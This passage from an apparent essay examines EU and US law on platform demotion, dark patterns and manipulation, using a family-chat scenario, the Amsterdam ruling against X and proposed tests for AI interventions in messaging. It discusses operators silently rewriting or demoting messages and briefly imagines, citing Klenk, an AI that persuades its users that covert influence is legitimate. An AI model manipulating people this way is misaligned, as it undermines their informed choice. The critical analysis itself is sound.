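Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict the visibility of a user's content. The requirement expressly covers demotion. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision.

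Article 17's duty to give notice applies only if the company acts because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. A platform that bans insults must tell the author when it demotes a comment for breaking that rule. If its terms allow insults and it demotes one because its ranking software predicts that readers will dislike it, the platform can argue that Article 17 doesn't apply. A platform can therefore avoid giving notice more easily if it treats hostility as a ranking factor than if it bans it.

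Article 27 covers part of this gap by requiring online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options for changing those factors. This is what Bovens calls type transparency. Article 17 is closer to token transparency, because it requires platforms to tell a particular author about a particular restriction.

Article 25 bans platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it has no threshold of significant harm. But it excludes practices covered by the EU's data protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices. A deceptive request for personal data therefore falls under data protection law, and a misleading subscription offer falls under consumer law. Friction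 in conversations often involves neither, so Article 25 may matter more there than in online shopping.

### The Amsterdam ruling against X

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, shared a news story on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse. X's automated system associated the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. His posts stopped appearing in search results and in the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and he found out about the restriction from other users.

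When he complained, X sent a standard reply that didn't mention the restriction. In January 2024, its lawyers told him which post had caused the restriction and confirmed that the post broke no rules. The restriction was a false positive, and X had already lifted it.

The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had breached Article 17. X argued that the article covers restrictions on specific posts, not on accounts. The court replied that making a whole account less visible also makes each of its posts less visible. It also rejected X's argument that it handles too many posts to explain every decision, because the Act imposes stricter duties on large platforms.

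The court declined to formally declare that X had broken Article 17, since Mekić by then knew the reason and hadn't claimed any harm from the breach. It awarded him $1.87 for the days when he hadn't received the full service he paid for. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called this the first damages award under the Digital Services Act, but the court awarded the money for breach of contract. The court also held that X couldn't rely on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time for any reason, and ordered X to give Mekić an effective way to contact it.

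The case shows how hard it is to enforce the right to notice when a company ignores it. Mekić learned of the restriction only because other people searched for his account, and he had the legal knowledge to sue without a lawyer. Notice also has a practical benefit, since people whose comments Facebook deleted with a warning later broke fewer rules.

Later decisions have put more pressure on platforms. Pinsent Masons reports that the Amsterdam court upheld penalty payments against X for failing to meet transparency duties under the Digital Services Act and data protection law. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, the same court ordered changes to Meta's apps, though only for the Netherlands. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), people who chose a chronological feed lost some features, and the apps went back to the personalised feed whenever they restarted.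 In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found the design of X's paid blue tick deceptive.

### Ana's message under EU rules

Ana's family chat falls outside many of these rules. The preamble to the Digital Services Act says that email and private messaging are not online platforms, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. Public groups and open channels can be platforms, but a group isn't public if a person decides whom to admit. Articles 25 and 27 therefore don't apply to the chat. Article 17 might apply if the chat service counts as hosting because it stores the messages, but not if it merely transmits them.

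| Version | In the private family chat | As a public post on a large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | No specific duty under the Digital Services Act | Allowed, unless its design misleads or manipulates Ana |
| Disguised delay | Consumer law may cover the false "sending" label | Article 25 or consumer law probably covers the false label |
| Silent rewrite | Consumer law may cover it, and the operator risks liability for its own wording | Article 25 or consumer law probably covers it, with the same risk of liability |
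| Unannounced demotion | Notice required only if the chat counts as hosting and the operator acted on its rules | Notice required if the operator acted on its rules, otherwise only a general explanation of ranking |

Consumer law is relevant because the operator is a business and Ana is its customer, even if the app is free. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, a regulator has to show that the practice would probably lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made, but doesn't have to show significant harm. A false delivery status might meet this test if it keeps people using an app they would otherwise leave, but is less likely to if it only affects whether Ana rings her brother.

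The operator risks liability because the Act protects companies that transmit other people's messages only if they don't modify the information, apart from technical changes that leave its integrity intact. If the silent rewrite introduced a false accusation against Ben, the operator could hardly claim that it had only passed on Ana's words.

Private messages also have a protection that public posts lack. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires countries to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or monitoring communications without those users' consent, and the 2026 amendment confirms that the AI Act doesn't affect this law. An operator that reads family messages on its servers to score their tone may therefore need consent from both Ana and Ben. Even the open prompt could raise this problem, though a check that runs on Ana's phone before she sends anything is easier to defend.

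### Dark patterns in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of these EU rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. In a 2022 report, FTC staff used the term *dark patterns* for designs that trick or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise have made and that may cause harm.

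The best-known cases involve money. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over a button layout that led Fortnite players to buy things by accident. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made cancelling difficult.

The law doesn't require a purchase, but a case is harder to make without one. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice or use of a product. The false "sending" label could meet that test if people would change apps once they knew it was false. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC usually looks for financial loss or a risk to health or safety. Emotional distress alone is seldom enough, so a quarrel between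 Ana and Ben would be a weak basis for a case.

Another case against Epic shows that the FTC can act on the design of conversations. The FTC alleged that Epic had unfairly exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment by turning on live voice and text chat by default. Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for them. But the danger in that case came from strangers contacting children, which is easier to prove than the harm of a misleading status on an adult's screen. Ana couldn't bring a case under this law herself, because only the FTC can enforce it.

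### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Sunstein thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated by companies or governments, and wants the law to protect at least part of that right. In *Manipulation As Theft*, he argues that some manipulators are thieves, and that the law should forbid theft whether it is done by force, lies or manipulation.

He also warns that a general legal right could be too vague for people to know what it forbids, and broad enough to catch ordinary behaviour. The law doesn't punish every lie or unkind act, and a ban on all manipulation might reach flattery and guilt trips. Under a rule based on his own definition, which tests for respect for reflective choice, an app designer would have to guess whether a notice such as "This message may hurt Ben" was allowed. A cautious company might remove the notice and keep a hidden ranking penalty that users are less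 likely to complain about.

Sunstein therefore recommends starting with bans on particular practices. EU law mostly starts with broad bans and then limits them. The AI Act's harm threshold makes its ban less likely to cover ordinary persuasion, but it also excludes most hidden interference in private conversations. A rule against showing a false delivery status would be clearer. It would forbid the disguised delay without requiring anyone to define manipulation or prove that Ana suffered significant harm, and it would still allow honest prompts.

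However, specific bans can quickly become outdated. An operator banned from showing "sending" might show nothing at all, and a program that tests thousands of designs could find a misleading one that legislators hadn't thought to ban. A broad ban like Article 25 could cover such a design, but the operator might not know that until a court ruled.

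## What tests should an intervention pass?

Chat app designers have to decide how to handle angry messages before a court defines manipulation. They can test their designs before release against criteria suggested by philosophers, AI developers and interface researchers. Most of these criteria concern the person using the AI and offer less to the person they are messaging.

### Published design criteria

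Klenk works within design for values, an approach in which a team chooses a value, defines it, asks the people affected for their views, and turns the definition into product requirements. He warns that the definition shapes what the team builds. A team that defines manipulation as hidden influence will add disclosures and may then consider the job done. Klenk objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, and that some manipulation works even when disclosed. One of his examples is a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. He leaves concrete design requirements to later work, and notes that an app can avoid manipulating people and still wrong them in other ways, such as by invading their privacy.

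*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, comes closer to a checklist. It distinguishes outcome harm, which results from what people are persuaded to do or believe, from process harm, which is damage to their ability to decide for themselves. The silent rewrite does process harm to Ben even if he and Ana make up. An honest prompt does no process harm, but it could still cause outcome harm if Ana deletes her message and Ben never hears about the fall.

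The paper ranks six groups of techniques by their risk of process harm. Deception and "manipulative strategies", which include threats and appeals to guilt, rank highest. In the middle are changes to the choice environment, such as defaults and selective presentation, as well as building rapport and making the AI seem human. Personalisation ranks lowest, because choosing a true reason that suits the listener doesn't weaken their judgement. By this ranking, the false word "sending" is riskier than moving a message down a list. But an operator that moves Ana's message down without telling her is also concealing something, so the move partly counts as deception.

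The low ranking of personalisation is doubtful for AI mediators. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation can make other tactics more effective, as when someone prone to anxiety receives frightening messages. A program that learns which senders respond to guilt combines personalisation with appeals to guilt, and a designer who checked each technique separately would underestimate the risk.

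In *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2025) started from conversations between people. They interviewed 14 certified trainers in Nonviolent Communication, the method behind SpeakSoftly's suggestions. They also asked 13 other people to keep a diary of their online conversations for six days and then sketch their own tools. One participant drew an ice cube that melts on the screen, to slow down a reply the user might regret. Another drew an example of what to avoid, a timer that deletes a message unless the user answers in time.

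From this work they derived three questions for designers. Do users feel that they chose what they said? Does the tool help people connect, or does it replace part of that connection? Does it draw attention to what people need, or to who is to blame? Wolfe and colleagues also describe what they call Empathy Fog, uncertainty about how much attention and effort a sender put into a message that AI helped to write. Senders can feel this uncertainty too, because making an effort for someone is part of what makes people feel close. They favour an AI that helps senders reflect and leaves the writing to them. Chan and colleagues built SpeakSoftly around these ideas. They also avoided making the AI a referee, because couples might then compete over who was right.

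The framework's questions about consent are the easiest to apply. Did the user adopt the tool deliberately? Do they know that it may change their language and behaviour, even for the better? Can they remove it, choose whom they use it with, and find the settings easily? Ana could answer yes to all of these and still mislead Ben, because the questions are only about the user.

A tool that acts on a whole group has no single user to ask. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) tried one with 12 university students. Teams of three role-played a dispute over how to divide limited resources. An AI called Spritz scored their recent messages from 0 to 1 for signs of misunderstanding or conflicting priorities. When a score reached 0.7, Spritz paused the discussion, questioned each member privately and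 posted an anonymous summary to the group.

Students liked how Spritz softened disagreement, but some doubted that an AI should give advice when it can't take responsibility for the result. Cheng and colleagues concluded that teams should be able to accept, postpone or dismiss an intervention. Members should also be able to review, change or withhold the AI's account of their views before the group sees it, and the AI should make clear when it switches from summarising to advising. These proposals are sensible but untested, and they come from a workshop held after a 15-minute exercise. The researchers also don't know how accurately Spritz detected tension. If it was often wrong, teams might have spent much of their time dismissing mistaken interventions.

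### Six tests

None of these works combines its criteria into a single list for messages between people. The six tests below draw on both the published criteria and the experimental evidence, and their thresholds are proposals, not established standards.

1. Visibility: can the people affected see the intervention and its purpose when it acts?
2. Relevance: does it direct their attention to something true that bears on the decision?
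3. Refusal: can they refuse it cheaply and without penalty?
4. Authorship: has the sender approved the words delivered, and does the recipient have an accurate idea of what they are reading?
5. Fairness: do errors and burdens fall evenly?
6. Endorsement: do people still approve of the intervention afterwards?

Visibility matters because people can't object to or work around something they don't know about. If Ana knew about the disguised delay, she could ring Ben. An operator can measure visibility by asking a random sample of users, immediately after the app intervenes, what it did and why. The intervention passes if most users answer correctly the first time it happens to them. A line on a help page will seldom be enough to meet that standard.

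An intervention should be relevant, because an influence respects people's judgement when it gives them something worth weighing. To measure relevance, the operator can take a random sample of flagged messages and ask independent readers whether the notice was true of each one. The readers should include people who write the way the sender does, since outsiders may mistake an affectionate insult for a real one. Whether the notice is right often enough to deserve the sender's attention depends on how common hostile messages are and how serious a mistake would be.

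An intervention should be easy to refuse, because even one that is open about its influence can wear people down. To test this, the operator can count the taps and seconds that refusing takes, check whether people later lose reach or features for refusing, and ask those who gave way whether they feared a penalty. The operator should also check whether someone with urgent news can send it at once and knows that they can. Time spent looking at a notice is a poor substitute for these measures. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) points out that researchers often treat a longer look at a warning as a sign that it works, when the reader may just be confused.

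The authorship test protects both people, because a message is evidence of what its sender thinks. The operator can compare its records with what senders approved, then ask recipients who they think chose the words, and when. Would the recipient understand the message differently after seeing those records? Ben certainly would if he learned of the silent rewrite. He might also read an apology differently if he learned that the AI suggested it and Ana accepted it with one tap. A small label such as "written with AI help" would partly solve that problem.

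Fairness needs a separate test because an average error rate can hide a group that bears most of the mistakes. The operator needs to count false alarms and missed insults separately for each dialect and community it serves. If it would drop the intervention were all users to face the worst-served group's error rates, it should not accept those rates for a minority.

Endorsement matters because most operators defend friction by saying that people will be glad of it. The operator should survey people the next day, after explaining how the intervention works, and include recipients and people who overrode it. The survey should check whether most of those who changed their messages still prefer the new version. Zubairu and colleagues warn that people tend to give answers that make them look good, and that the usual measures can't separate distrust of flagged content from distrust of the warning.

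A user's approval also doesn't make concealed influence acceptable. Klenk notes that people have a questionable record of recognising manipulation, and imagines an AI that convinces its users that covert influence is legitimate. Those users would endorse whatever the AI did to them.

An intervention should be tested repeatedly because systems and users both change. Klenk argues for continued monitoring because manipulation may appear only after release. Twitter's prompt lost some of its effect as people got used to it, so a notice that made users stop and think in its first week may only add an extra tap by its tenth.

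### When most warnings are wrong

The relevance test is harder to pass than a classifier's accuracy suggests. Suppose an app handles a million messages, 2 per cent of them hostile. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, the same rates as in the family chat described at the start.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
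| Warnings shown | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |

Of the 67,000 warnings, 49,000 (73 per cent) flag harmless messages. If the notice reads "Your message is hostile", it tells the senders of those messages something untrue. Defenders of pause prompts say that the notice gives people a reason to reconsider, but a sender who trusts the app and softens a harmless message has acted on false information.

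The warning is still somewhat informative, since a flagged message has a 27 per cent chance of being hostile, compared with 2 per cent for a given message before any warning appears. An honest notice could read "Our software flags some messages for a second look, and it is often wrong. Do you want to reread this one?" This prompts Ana to check her message but lets her judge it herself. If she rereads it and changes the word "coward", her reason comes from her own message and what she knows about Ben.

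False alarms are easier to justify when a prompt responds to threats of violence than when it responds to rudeness. Missing a threat could be disastrous and checking takes seconds, so the prompt is like a smoke alarm, which people keep even though burnt toast sets it off more often than fire. Missing a rude message does less harm, and people who see frequent false alarms learn to dismiss the prompt unread.

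False alarms can also make an intervention look more successful than it is. Twitter's users cancelled 9 per cent of the replies that triggered its prompt. If people in this example cancelled at that rate whether or not the warning was correct, they would drop 1,620 hostile messages and 4,410 harmless ones. People who have written nothing hostile would probably cancel less often, but an operator that counted every cancellation as an insult prevented would still count some harmless messages as successes.

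A stricter classifier can solve much of the problem. For 95 per cent of its warnings to be correct while it still catches 18,000 hostile messages, the app could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 1,000. Twitter's raters judged 95 per cent of its prompts correct, and hostile replies weren't much more common there. In the experiment by Katsaros and colleagues, users who never saw the prompt sent an average of about 199 replies, of which the software scored 6.2 as offensive. Katsaros and colleagues don't report how many offensive replies the software missed, and a threshold that strict may miss many.

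The same notice can also be more reliable for some people than for others. Suppose speakers of another dialect send the same share of hostile messages, but the classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of their harmless ones. Only about 16 per cent of the warnings they see would be correct. They would be right to take the notice less seriously, but they couldn't know that if the operator reported only the classifier's overall accuracy.

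### Four real interventions

The table applies the tests to Twitter's prompt for offensive replies, the accuracy adverts on Facebook and Twitter, Nextdoor's filter, and the experiments that reordered political feeds. "Unknown" means the published results don't show whether the intervention passes the test.

| Test | Twitter's prompt | Accuracy adverts | Nextdoor's filter | Feed reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
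| Visibility | Passes | Passes, though people may not know why they were chosen | Partly passes for readers, fails for authors | Fails if a platform does it without notice |
| Relevance | Passes | Passes | Hard to apply, because the filter withholds content | Disputed |
| Refusal | Passes | Passes, unless the adverts become too frequent | Readers can reveal comments, but authors can't refuse | Participants could refuse the study, but authors had no choice |
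| Authorship | Passes | Passes | Leaves words intact, but misleads authors about who sees them | Same as Nextdoor |
| Fairness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Endorsement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Twitter's prompt does well on the first four tests, but little is known about the people who saw it. Katsaros and colleagues say they don't know how the prompt affected users' experience of Twitter, and suggest that someone replying to an attack might see it as an unjustified obstacle to self-defence. A rater may correctly judge the words of such a reply toxic without recognising that the user was defending themselves. The researchers also published no error rates for different groups of users, so the prompt could often have been wrong for one group despite the figure of 95 per cent.

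The accuracy adverts avoid the false-positive problem because they make no claim about the post on a user's screen. "Think about whether it's true" is sound advice even to someone who is about to share a true story. The Twitter campaign may not avoid this problem, because it targeted people for what they had shared. Scrolling past one advert takes no effort, but the refusal test should count the burden of about three a day. Zubairu and colleagues cite a finding that people who considered accuracy prompts useful were less inclined to share misinformation. That finding doesn't show how many people wanted the prompts, or whether careful people were more likely to appreciate them.

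Nextdoor's filter reduced views of offensive posts far more than any prompt could, but Grüning and Katsaros describe it as opaque by design. Readers could switch on hidden comments, but the researchers describe no such option for posts that disappeared from the feed. Concealment matters more on Nextdoor than on most networks because members join with their real names and home addresses, and a hidden post may come from a neighbor. Grüning and Katsaros recommend combining the filter with a notice to the author, which nobody has yet tested there. That notice and a visible marker in place of each hidden post would correct most of the filter's failures on visibility.

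Whether feed reranking passes these tests depends partly on who does it. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and knew that something might change, but a platform that secretly reranked everyone's feed would fail the visibility test. If the platform offered a setting called "show fewer hostile posts", readers could see it and refuse it. The relevance test is harder to apply because it requires a standard for what an accurate picture of public opinion looks like. The experiments can't provide that standard because they measured people's feelings.

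The bottom two rows are empty for all four interventions, although each was tested in a large or careful trial. Researchers counted what people posted, shared and viewed, or measured how they felt about political opponents. An operator could fill both rows with a short next-day survey and a breakdown of errors by group, which would cost little compared with the trials.

### Manipulation, justification and conflicts between the tests

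The visibility, relevance and authorship tests mainly help determine whether an intervention manipulates people, since they concern concealment, false or irrelevant reasons, and deception. The fairness test concerns whether the intervention is justified. A classifier that misreads one dialect is unfair to its speakers, but the misreading alone doesn't manipulate them. The refusal test concerns both questions, because strong pressure can be manipulative, while a small, pointless burden is only hard to justify. Endorsement mainly helps show whether an intervention is justified, since people can be grateful for being tricked or resent honest advice.

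The tests sometimes conflict. Writers may endorse an AI version that gives readers a false impression of them, as many did in the study by Röttger and colleagues. The authorship test should take priority in such cases, because the sender can't consent for the recipient. But that test needs an exception for people who filter the messages they receive, such as a parent with an abusive former partner, because the sender never approves the softened words.

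Visibility can also work against easy refusal. If the app intervenes often and shows a notice each time, the notices become a burden. Intervening less often is a better solution than hiding the notices, which would conceal the intervention. Fairness also conflicts with privacy, because an operator can't compare error rates between dialects without some record of who uses which, and many people wouldn't want a chat company to keep one. The operator could instead ask paid volunteers from each community to supply and label test messages, which would give less precise figures but require no profile of its users.

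The six tests are a checklist, not a definition of manipulation. Klenk has a practical objection to definitions that join several criteria with an "or", which is that a remedy for one kind of manipulation may do nothing for another. This would be a decisive objection if the tests were a definition, but in a checklist it is useful that each failure needs a different repair. A notice that fails on visibility needs a clearer label, while one that fails on relevance needs a better classifier or a more modest claim.

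Klenk could still object that the relevance test covers only the notice, not why the operator chose it. A program that selects notices only for the edits they produce could therefore pass as long as those notices happen to be true. This is another reason to repeat the test after release.

Cohen might call the tests too demanding, since the tactful aunt would fail several of them. But Ben can question his aunt and has no such way to check on an operator.

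A privacy advocate would object that all six tests apply only after the software has read Ana's message, which it must do to decide whether the message deserves a notice. An intervention could pass every test while the operator kept a permanent record of her quarrels with her brother. Wolfe and colleagues address this better in their consent questions, where they ask whether users know that a tool is collecting emotional data, whether they agreed to it, and whether they can permanently erase the data.
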